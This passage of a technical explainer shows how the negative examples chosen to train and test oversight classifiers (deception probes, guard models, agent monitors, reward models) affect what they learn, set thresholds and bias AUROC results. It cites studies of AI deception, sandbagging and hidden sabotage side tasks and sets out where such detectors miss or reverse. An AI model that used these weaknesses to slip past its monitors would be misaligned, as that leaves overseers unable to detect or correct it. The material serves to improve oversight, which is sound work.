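# How the choice of negative examples shapes oversight classifiers and probes

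## Oversight classifiers and their negative examples

An oversight classifier is a model that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states to find unwanted behaviour, such as lying to a user, sabotaging a task or helping with a cyberattack. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers because staff could not read every conversation, and because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop people who try hard to get round the refusals. Developers build a classifier from examples of the behaviour it should flag and examples they choose to represent everything else. Their choice of the second group, the negative examples, affects what the classifier learns, how often it raises a false alarm and how far anyone can trust its test results.

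### Four kinds of classifier

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token it computes, layer after layer, long lists of numbers that feed into its prediction of the next token. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and gives out a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest of them, x₁ to xₙ stand for the activations of the n tokens in a prompt, all from one chosen layer, and w for a list of weights that training has fixed, one weight per activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and averages over the tokens:

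score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

If a token had only two activations, 3 and 1, and the weights were 2 and −1, that token would contribute 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 to the score. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the sum works the same way. The score is then converted to a number between 0 and 1, and if that number exceeds a threshold, the system can block the request or send it for closer inspection. Probes add little computation because the language model computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation required to use a second language model as the classifier.

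A guard model is a second language model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's response "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and gives a category such as violence or self-harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, presents a guard model that classifies only prompts, before they reach the main model.

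Monitors score the actions of an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or calling other software. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave language models the record of an agent's work up to a given step, without the agent's private reasoning, and had them rate how suspicious that step was from 0 to 100. They also used probes for this task. The two categories overlap because a monitor is defined by its task and a probe by its kind of input.

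A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that scores how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train a language model towards better-scoring answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each training example for the reward model pairs a chosen answer with a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the model learns what makes an answer good only by contrast with a worse one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about refusal or format but not subtle truthfulness.

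### What stands for "not a lie"

A positive example is an example of what the classifier should flag, and a negative example is one it should leave alone. In a reward model the rejected answer plays the negative part. (Usage varies: the Qwen report calls its safe prompts "positive".)

Suppose a developer wants a lie detector for a chatbot. She collects a thousand lies that the chatbot told and, for comparison, a thousand sentences from an encyclopedia. A classifier will probably separate the two sets easily. Once deployed, however, it has to score everything the chatbot writes, including bedtime stories, Python code, jokes, opinions about restaurants, and answers that are wrong only because the model had the facts wrong. None of this is a lie, and hardly any of it resembles an encyclopedia. A story about a dragon, for example, is full of false sentences, and the training data doesn't determine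 how the detector will score it. The developer can't collect every kind of text that isn't a lie, so she has to choose which kinds to use as negative examples.

Researchers disagree about which examples count as negatives. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want to detect strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Under that definition, honest errors, invented facts and even known falsehoods without deceptive intent are all negatives, but Smith and colleagues think it is unclear where role-play belongs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a model as lying if it plays a flat-earther and asserts that the Earth is flat, because the user receives the same false content whatever the reason for it.

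Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false, not for true statements that mislead. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents handle email, shopping and payments under pressure. It counts a true but misleading statement as a positive example if the agent left out a material fact it knew, but does not count a failed task that the agent reports faithfully. For example, an agent might finish half a job and truthfully describe that half without mentioning that the rest is undone. This is a positive example in *AgentDecept* and a negative one for Hollinsworth and colleagues. If a detector is built on one definition and tested on the other, some of its measured errors will come from the difference between the definitions.

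A guard model's score also depends on where the test set draws the line between harmless and harmful content. The Qwen guard model has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On the test set ToxicChat, the largest version had an F1 score (a measure out of 100 that both misses and false alarms lower) of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, a test set that draws the line in a different place, strict mode scored higher, with 91.4 to loose mode's 76.0.

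Negative sets also vary widely in size. Among the eight earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, one uses a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers "yes" and "no", so its negative set is one word. Another uses 129,776 truthful and dishonest responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues' FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts, exactly half of which contain no falsehood.

For agents, researchers must also decide what counts as one example. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents with a hidden side task, they labelled every step from the first act of sabotage onwards as positive. They labelled the agent's earlier steps as negative, along with all the steps of agents that had no side task.

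### Training, threshold and test

Developers need negative examples at three points, and a bad choice does different damage at each.

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until positive examples score high and negative examples score low. The classifier learns roughly how much more likely an input is among the positives than among the negatives, so it can use any difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. A poor negative set in training therefore damages the classifier itself. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes built from one contrasting pair of instructions and a simple dataset raise false alarms on non-deceptive responses, even in straightforward scenarios.

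After training, developers set a threshold, the score above which the classifier raises an alarm. They usually run the classifier on harmless examples and choose a threshold that few of them exceed. A poor set of examples doesn't change the classifier's scores, but it puts the threshold in the wrong place. If the examples look less suspicious than real traffic, the threshold ends up too low and users trigger more false alarms than the developers planned for. If they look more suspicious than real traffic, the threshold ends up too high and some harmful cases score below it.

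A poor negative set in testing misleads the people who use the results to decide whether to deploy the classifier, although testing doesn't change the classifier itself.

Kramár and colleagues took some care to separate the negative examples they used for training, setting thresholds and testing. Their everyday harmless traffic for training came from one Google product, and the traffic for setting thresholds and testing came from another. They set thresholds on non-coding prompts and tested only on coding prompts. They used hard negatives, harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones (such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked), in training and testing but not to set the threshold. They used very long harmless prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, only in testing. They separated the data this way to avoid tuning the threshold to the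 kind of material on which they would report results.

### Counting the errors

The basic measures need only a table of counts. The numbers here are invented, for a lie detector at one particular threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies (positive examples) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other texts (negative examples) | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the classifier wrongly flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of positive examples that it misses, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Raising the threshold trades one error for the other: perhaps only 5 harmless texts would now set off the alarm, but 40 lies would get through. Each rate uses its own row and no other, which means that the false positive rate is a fact about those particular 1,000 texts as much as about the detector. (Where lies are rare,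 even a low false positive rate can leave most alarms false.)

To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold, according to Google's course page on the measure. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. The table allows 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs, and if the lie scores higher in 97,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.97. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score higher than positives.

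That independence is convenient, but a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs at a strict threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for false claims on 37 deceptive agent runs and 295 others, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. This means that, on average, only about six of the 295 other runs scored higher than a given deceptive run. But with the threshold set so that 1% of neutral turns would trigger it, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few deceptive runs, but the gap is too wide for the small sample to explain. The false-alarm rates are also per turn, not per run. Runs in this benchmark average 16 turns, so if false alarms fell on turns independently, a rate of 1% per turn would set off an alarm in about 15% of harmless runs.

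There is a second limit, and it comes from the negative set. The AUROC is an average over the negative examples in the test. If a share p of them are encyclopedia sentences and the rest are stories, then

AUROC = p × AUROC(encyclopedia) + (1 − p) × AUROC(stories)

If the test contains no stories, the second term drops out, and the detector can rank every story above every lie without lowering its AUROC. Including a few stories hardly helps. If they make up 2% of the negatives and the detector ranks all of them above every lie, the AUROC can still be 0.98. We therefore can't infer from a high AUROC how the detector scores harmless material that is absent from the test, and we can infer very little about material that is scarce in it.

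von Klinski and colleagues provide a clean case. They had language models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and collected the false answers. The truthful answers for comparison came from the same models under the ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant. One earlier probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.862 on the model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then placed the same truthful answers after the flat-earther's instruction (or that of whichever character the question belonged to), so that the instruction no longer gave the label away. The false answers and their setting stayed as they were. Only the negative examples had changed, and the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

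### Distribution shift, on-policy and off-policy text

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was built on and the data it is later used on, and it can be a difference in length alone. Kramár and colleagues made very long harmless prompts by attaching whole code repositories to short coding requests from their own test set. One of their probe designs, trained on short prompts, wrongly flagged 1.12% of the short requests and 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. A different design with the same training data flagged none of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 87.88% of the long attacks, compared with 9.98% of the short ones. The probe's design therefore helped determine whether the lack of long training prompts led to false alarms or misses.

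Another common shift is in who wrote the text. Text is on-policy if the monitored model wrote it in the context where the classifier scores it, and off-policy if it came from another source and a researcher inserted it as though the model had written it. In the experiment by von Klinski and colleagues, the truthful answers became off-policy once they followed the flat-earther's instruction, because the model was unlikely to give them there. Some of the fall from 0.862 may therefore reflect how unlikely those answers were in that setting, as the researchers suggest. Zhang and colleagues replayed runs by Google's Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and built their probe on GLM-4.7-Flash's activations, so all of the text was off-policy for the probed model.

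Researchers accept off-policy text largely because models rarely lie unprompted. In most of FIBS, Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained falsehoods by giving a model a hidden instruction to deceive, then deleting the instruction from the stored transcript. They obtained honest corrections of earlier lies the same way, but honest answers in honest conversations needed no hidden instruction. Every answer in this group that a model wrote without a hidden instruction is therefore a negative example, which gives a probe a clue unrelated to honesty. The corrections weaken this clue, as do other parts of the dataset where models lie on-policy. The researchers added off-policy examples to those parts so that a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut. Their results suggest that off-policy training can carry over to agents' own actions. The best probes, built almost entirely on other models' text,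 reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the actions agents took in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated sabotage tasks.

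## How negative examples determine what a classifier learns

Probes and guard models commonly learn by minimising the logistic loss, or a close relative of it. The classifier gives each training text a probability s of being positive. The loss is −log s if the text is positive and −log(1 − s) if it is negative, so confident mistakes cost the most. Now take all the training texts with the same activations x, and suppose that a share r of them are positive. Their average loss is

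−r log s − (1 − r) log(1 − s)

which is smallest when s = r. With enough examples, and enough freedom in the shape of its score, the classifier's output at x therefore approaches the share of positives among training texts like x. (The pairwise loss of reward models is a separate case, which a later section covers.)

Bayes' rule breaks that share into parts. If the score is the log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), then

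score(x) = log p(x | positive) − log p(x | negative) + log(n₊ / n₋)

Here p(x | positive) is how common x is among the positive examples, p(x | negative) is how common it is among the negative ones, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The last term is the same for every text, so it shifts all scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) gives this result for any two sets of data, if the samples are large.

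A lie detector trained against encyclopedia sentences scores a property by how much more often it appears in the lies than in the encyclopedia, whether or not the property has anything to do with lying. Suppose 20% of the lies mention a person who doesn't exist, compared with 0.5% of the encyclopedia sentences. On that property alone, the ratio is 40 and the score is log 40, about 3.7, which is strong evidence of a lie. If the encyclopedia sentences are replaced with short stories, 40% of which mention such a person, the ratio drops to 0.5 and the score to −0.7. An invented person now counts as mild evidence that a text is not a lie, even though the lies haven't changed.

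This convergence is hard to achieve in practice, especially when the negatives are very easy. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives the example of two bell curves with variance 1, centred on m and −m. The correct weight for telling them apart is 2m. But if m is large, finite samples from the two curves won't overlap, and the loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so without a penalty on large weights the estimate grows without limit. More data helps little. In a similar toy problem, *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes et al., 2020) found that an exponential increase in sample size produced only a linear decrease in error. A developer whose negatives look nothing like her positives can thus end up with a classifier that separates her training data perfectly, but whose scores in the gap between the two sets mean very little.

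### Kinds of text with no weight

"Not a lie" covers many kinds of text, so it helps to write the negative class as a mixture:

p(x | negative) = π₁ p₁(x) + π₂ p₂(x) + … + π_K p_K(x)

Each p_k(x) is how common x is within one kind of harmless text, such as factual statements, fiction or code, and π_k is that kind's share of the negative set, so the shares add up to 1. The training loss on the negatives is likewise a sum of the average loss on each kind multiplied by its share.

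If fiction has a share of zero, its term drops out of the loss, and the classifier can give stories any score without doing worse in training. The log-ratio formula doesn't determine the score either, because a story that resembles neither the lies nor the harmless texts in the training data has a probability near zero in both sets, which makes the ratio close to 0/0. The score then depends on how the classifier extrapolates from the texts it was trained on. According to *Noise Contrastive Meta-Learning for Conditional Density Estimation using Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2019), the contrasting examples in this kind of training must cover every region where the real data can fall if the classifier is to recover how the real data are distributed. That condition concerns only the region where positives occur, so it doesn't guarantee anything about text that is unlike both sets.

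In principle, including a small share of fiction among the negatives is very different from including none. If fiction makes up 1% of the negatives, a text that appears only in fiction among the negatives has an ideal score higher by log 100, or about 4.6, than if the negatives were all fiction. A flexible classifier with plenty of data can still give such texts low scores, because lies that read exactly like stories are rare and the scores are very low to begin with. A linear probe is less able to do this because it uses one set of weights for every kind of text, and a kind that contributes 1% of the loss has little effect on them.

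Truth probes can misclassify a kind of statement that was missing from their training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, wrote statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a language model has no basis for treating as true or false. They then tested three earlier kinds of probe, trained only on true and false statements, on 16 open models. They counted a statement as "neither" if a statistical check ruled out both labels or could not rule out either. The probes still often confidently classified the made-up statements as true or false. Probes also trained on examples of "neither" did substantially better, although part of that gain is unsurprising because they were tested on a class they had already seen in training.

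### A worked example with three features

For a linear probe the effect of the negative set can be calculated by hand. If the activations of positives and negatives form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, the log-ratio is a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here, μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples, and ∝ means "equal up to a positive scale factor". Σ is the covariance matrix, a square table of how much each pair of activations varies together among examples of the same class. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, reduces the weight of directions in which texts of the same class differ a lot. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score has a higher AUROC if the bell-shape assumption holds. The negative examples affect the formula through both μ₋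 and Σ.

Suppose a model had only three activations. The first measures whether a text presents as fact something the model represents as false, the second measures how much of the content is invented, and the third measures how unusual the wording is. Lies average (1, 1, 1) and plain facts average (0, 0, 0), and within each kind of text the three features vary independently and by the same amount. Σ⁻¹ therefore only rescales the weights, and a probe trained on lies and facts has w = (1, 1, 1). Lies score 3 on average and facts score 0, so a natural threshold is 1.5, halfway between them.

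On falsehood, invention and odd wording, fiction averages (0, 2, 0), because a story is highly invented but is not presented as fact. Code averages (0, 0, 2). Both score 2, and the probe flags both. It has learned to respond equally to all three features because they always occurred together in its training data.

If fiction makes up half of the negative set, the average negative example becomes (0, 1, 0), the difference from the lies is (1, 0, 1), and the weight on invention becomes zero. The negatives now vary more along the invention axis, but this doesn't change the weight, because the difference that Σ⁻¹ rescales is zero on that axis.

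| Kind of text | Average features | Negatives are facts: w = (1, 1, 1), threshold 1.5 | Negatives are facts and fiction: w = (1, 0, 1), threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | (1, 1, 1) | 3, flagged | 2, flagged |
| Facts | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Fiction | (0, 2, 0) | 2, flagged | 0 |
| Code | (0, 0, 2) | 2, flagged | 2, flagged |

Adding the stories eliminated the false alarms on stories but did not reduce those on code. A later section discusses a real lie detector that shows much the same pattern.

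The toy example is deliberately simple. The weight on invention is exactly zero only because fiction is twice as invented as lies and makes up half of the negatives. With a larger share of fiction, the weight would be negative. The features are also few, independent and known in advance, whereas a real model has thousands of activations that vary together. Finally, the probe is linear, but the exact log-ratio is curved once the negatives contain two separate clusters. The intermediate level of invention typical of lies is then the most suspicious, and no weighted sum of the features can express that.

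Because a probe can draw on thousands of activations, it may also be able to learn to score one kind of text differently while barely changing its scores for the rest. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on 21 models to separate true statements from everything else, which included false statements, statements from fiction and statements about made-up entities. They then moved one of these kinds, such as the fictional statements, to the "true" side and retrained. The retrained probes rejected few of the genuinely true statements that the original probes had accepted. The median across models stayed below 2% for statements about cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. This evidence is indirect, because the test changed labels rather than adding new kinds of text, and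 it tracked only true statements. It suggests that relabelling one kind of text can leave a probe's scores for other kinds largely unchanged. If so, developers have little reason to expect that adding stories to the training data will also fix a probe's scores for code.

### Why probes of different types react differently

Σ⁻¹ made no difference in the toy example, but in general it does, and researchers often leave it out. A difference-of-means probe uses only μ₊ − μ₋ as its weights. A principal-component probe uses the direction in which the examples vary most. Logistic regression finds weights by minimising the logistic loss over the individual examples. These three types can respond quite differently to the same added negatives.

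The table below shows this in the toy example when fiction makes up 10% of the negatives instead of half. Lies are still half of all examples, and the threshold in each row is halfway between the average scores of the lies and the negatives. The noise in each feature has a variance of 0.1, except in the last row, where it is assumed to be negligible, so that a flat boundary separates the two sets completely.

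| Type of probe | Weights | Threshold | Average score of fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0.8, 1) | 1.48 | 1.6, flagged |
| Difference of means with Σ⁻¹ | (1, 0.29, 1) | 1.17 | 0.57, not flagged |
| First principal component | (1, 1.07, 1) | 1.64 | 2.14, flagged |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0, not flagged |

The difference-of-means probe weights every example equally, so a tenth of the negatives can move their average only a little. Σ⁻¹ helps because it reduces the weight of features that vary widely within a class, and the stories make the negatives vary widely in invention. Developers can rarely use Σ⁻¹ itself, because a model has thousands of activations and Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than activations. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ. A small λ keeps most of the correction, while a very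 large one brings back the plain difference of means, so the methods in the top two rows of the table differ only in the size of λ.

The principal-component probe went the wrong way and gave invention more weight than before. It ignores labels when it looks for its direction, as *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) explains, and stories lie far from everything else on the invention axis, which increases the variation there. The effect can be worse. If fiction is half of the negatives and lies are less than half of all examples, the first principal component is invention and nothing else. Facts then score 0, lies 1 and fiction 2, and no threshold can pick out the lies. (Some researchers take principal components of the differences between paired examples instead, which removes whatever the two members of a pair share.)

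Logistic regression depends most on examples near the boundary, because a text far on the correct side adds almost nothing to the loss. Sadeghi and Becker point out that if there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are separable, logistic regression approaches the widest-margin boundary as its penalty on large weights goes to zero. Only the closest examples determine that boundary. A few stories can therefore shift it as much as a thousand would, while another thousand encyclopedia sentences, which are far from any lie, would not move it.

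This sensitivity doesn't always make logistic regression the better choice. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) argues that the direction logistic regression finds can tilt away from the one in which a model represents truth, to cancel another feature that varies in the training data. The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes a more general trade-off: weights calculated from class averages and Σ make better use of limited data if the bell-shape assumption is correct, while logistic regression is more robust if it is not. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a negative set that mixes facts, stories and code.

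How much the choice matters is less clear in real models than the toy suggests. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes carried over to new datasets about as well as logistic regression on the two larger Llama 2 models, but did worse on the smallest. Changing the training data had a visible effect. In sentences such as "The city of Beijing is in China", a close association between the two names goes with truth, but inserting "not" makes it go with falsehood. Probes trained on both versions were more accurate on other datasets, on average, than probes trained on the plain statements alone. Much of that gain came from other sentences containing "not", but training on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together also helped on datasets with a very different structure. This fits the idea that the added examples broke a link between truth and some other feature, much as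 fiction broke the link between lying and invention in the toy.

### More negatives and more varied negatives

Developers usually have far more harmless examples than harmful ones, and must decide whether to train on all the harmless examples or discard most of them to balance the two classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compared these approaches in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. One task was to recognise spam among Enron emails, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The other was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs. They kept only examples where the model evidently knew the right answer. The imbalanced probes trained on a few positives and either 1,750 negatives (spam) or 340 (honesty), while the balanced probes trained on only as many negatives as positives. Every test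 set was half positive and half negative.

With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, averaged over the five probe designs that scored highest in that range. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. The gain in recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 0.093 to 0.015 on spam but rose from 0.034 to 0.041 on honesty, so the larger negative set may still be useful when a strict threshold matters.

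These are averages over the best designs, and not every design benefited. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, had a lower AUROC with the imbalanced data. Tyagi and Heimersheim also weighted the linear probes' loss so that the few positives counted as much in total as the many negatives, which gave these probes some protection from the imbalance. The results may not hold if a developer adds negatives without such weighting.

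The gain fades because a probe trained on more examples of each class already has little random error to remove. In a difference-of-means probe, the random error in each weight has a variance of σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples and σ² is the variance of that activation within a class. With five examples of each class, this is 0.4σ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 cuts it to about 0.2σ², and more negatives can't reduce it below that because the five positives alone contribute 0.2σ². With 100 examples of each class, raising the negatives to 1,750 cuts the variance by nearly the same proportion, but only from 0.02σ² to about 0.011σ².

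Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove a more general version for the direction a linear classifier learns when it separates examples of a concept from randomly drawn ones, which is how developers build many probes. If the positives are fixed and the number N of random negatives grows, the variance of the learned direction falls roughly as 1/N. They confirm this for logistic regression, difference of means and other methods on images, tables and text, including the activations of a small language model. However, the direction converges to a limit that depends on the source of the negatives. Adding more negatives from the same source therefore gives a more precise estimate of the same direction, even if it isn't the one the developer wants.

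For logistic regression without class weighting, Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what the limit is. If the negatives are bell-shaped and their number grows without bound while the positives stay few, the weights tend to

w = Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀)

where μ₀ and Σ₀ are the average and covariance of the negatives alone, and x̄ is the average of the positives. The constant term of the classifier absorbs the imbalance by falling towards minus infinity. All that remains of the positives is their average, and everything else in the formula comes from the negative set. Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a disease target. He replaced all 608 with a single point at their average, and the six weights changed by little compared with their sampling uncertainty.

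The result requires negatives on every side of the positives' average. In one of Owen's examples, the negatives are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and two positives average 1.25, so no negative lies above that average. With more negatives from the same range, the weight rose from 2.85 (10 negatives) to 9.54 (100,000 negatives) and showed no sign of converging.

The distinction between quantity and variety may also explain the results when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their email probes on a second spam dataset, made up of text messages. With 1 to 10 positives, imbalanced training changed AUROC by +0.012 and recall by −0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, the changes were −0.011 and −0.059. They call these results inconclusive. The extra negatives were all Enron emails, so they could improve the probe's estimate of ordinary office mail but perhaps little else. The experiment can't separate the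 effects of quantity and variety, though, because 1,750 emails also include more kinds of email than five do.

In the toy example, using a million plain facts as negatives leaves the weights at (1, 1, 1) and the threshold at 1.5, so the probe still flags fiction and code. If the negatives are one third facts, one third fiction and one third code, the difference of means is (1, ⅓, ⅓) and the threshold is about 1.06. Fiction and code then both score 0.67, below the threshold, while lies score 1.67. This holds however few examples there are, as long as the averages are accurate.

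## Positive and negative examples that differ in more than one way

A developer can match each negative example closely to a positive one instead of collecting many kinds of harmless text. The two examples form a contrast pair, meant to differ in one respect, such as whether an answer is a lie, and to share everything else, such as topic and length. Whatever they share cancels out in the difference between them, which leaves fewer accidental cues for a probe to pick up. But changing only one property is hard. Any other property that changes along with the intended one is a confounder, and the developer can't separate the two using the training data.

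A little algebra shows what can go wrong. Let y be 1 for a lie and −1 for a truthful answer, and let c be 1 or −1 depending on whether some other property is present, such as disobeying an instruction. Suppose a probe's score is

score = a·y + b·c

where a and b depend on the probe's weights and on how the model encodes each property. If c equals y throughout the training data, the score there is (a + b)·y. A probe with a = 1 and b = 0 then does exactly as well in training as one with a = 0 and b = 1, and equally well on any test data collected in the same way. On a test where c is always the opposite of y, the score becomes (a − b)·y. If b is larger than a, the probe ranks truthful answers above lies, and the AUROC falls below 0.5. If c is the same for every test example, it shifts all scores equally and only a matters.

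Whether lying or a confounder contributes more to a probe's score depends partly on how strongly the language model encodes each one. A difference-of-means probe gives each property a weight proportional to how strongly the activations encode it, and that strength multiplies the weight when the probe scores a text. A confounder encoded twice as strongly as lying therefore contributes four times as much to the score.

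### An early case: negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt probes that separated true statements from false ones, using LLaMA 30B. The training statements were mostly simple assertions such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". The last-layer probe classified 82.6% of scientific statements left out of training correctly. On negated versions of such statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), its accuracy was 40.8%, which is worse than guessing, because about half of the statements were true. They then added the original scientific statements and 550 statements about companies that contained a negation to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose to only 52.6%, or 60.1% at the best of the three layers they tried.

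Levinstein and Herrmann also argued more generally that developers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and that among such statements many properties coincide with truth, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. To separate "true" from "commonly believed", developers need false statements that most people believe and true statements that most people don't. Some of these are easy to find, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that developers can rule out every property that coincides with truth without using statements whose labels are disputed.

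Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the negation failure in *Truth is Universal*. In the models they studied, true and false statements separate along two directions. One is the same for all statements, while the other reverses when a statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on plain assertions can use any mixture of the two. The researchers trained on both plain and negated statements to isolate the first direction. Their classifier detected lies in more realistic conversations with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

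The failure also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on plain statements, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last layers of their model, where negation should have caused less trouble. They also used an older model and small neural networks instead of linear probes, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

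### The instruction pair

For deception, a common recipe keeps the statement the same and changes the instruction before it. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, adapted it to detect strategic deception. Natarajan and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Take about 200 short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
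2. Put each statement into two conversations as the model's answer. One conversation begins "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world". The other has "deceptive" in place of "honest".
3. Run the language model on both conversations and record the activations at one layer for every token of the answer except the last five. Without those tokens, the probe sees "The blue whale is the" but not how the sentence ends, so it can't simply learn whether the statement is true.
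4. Average the activations over the remaining tokens and train a logistic regression to predict which instruction came first.

The developer then runs the probe on answers the model writes itself and treats a high score as a sign of deception. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached AUROCs above 0.96 on Llama 3.3 70B in tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). But when Natarajan and colleagues used the same default instructions with the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC on sandbagging was 0.518.

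The answer is word for word the same in both conversations of the pair, so neither contains a lie that the model chose to tell. The instruction differs, which changes the character the model is supposed to play, how likely the statement is in that context, and whether the statement does what the instruction asked. A true statement after the "deceptive" instruction is honest and doesn't do what the instruction asked, yet it serves as an example of deception. Dropping the last five tokens makes it harder to detect whether the statement matches the instruction, though a longer statement may be recognisably true before it ends.

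Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, worked out how often the two possible labels agree when the model writes its own answers. Half of the examples follow each instruction, and the deceptive one always calls for a lie. The labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" then agree on a share

γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

of the examples, where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. Gemma 2 9B never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the deceptive one, so γ was 1 and the two labels were identical. With Llama 3.1 8B the rates were 11.8% and 68.8%, which gives a γ of about 0.785. That leaves roughly a fifth of the examples on which a researcher could check which label a probe follows.

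If researchers insert the answers, there may be no such check. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, the inserted answers didn't commit to a value, so they couldn't be lies. Probes still distinguished the instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989, which fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 when the test used new wordings and new questions. A good score on this task is therefore not evidence that a probe can detect lies.

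Jayabahu's main experiment used a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Gemma 2 9B, trained by reward, lied to rivals every time. A probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, at the last layer. The probe may have learned the answer the model should give instead of the true bit, since the two are always the same in conversations with allies, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. It had about twice as many examples and may only have read a stored copy of the bit, which was stated in the prompt, but its score shows that the information was present.

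Training data with this ambiguity doesn't always produce a reversed probe. Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, trained under slightly different instructions. Both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. A developer could not have determined from the ally data which probe to use.

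### Fifteen personas and three confounders

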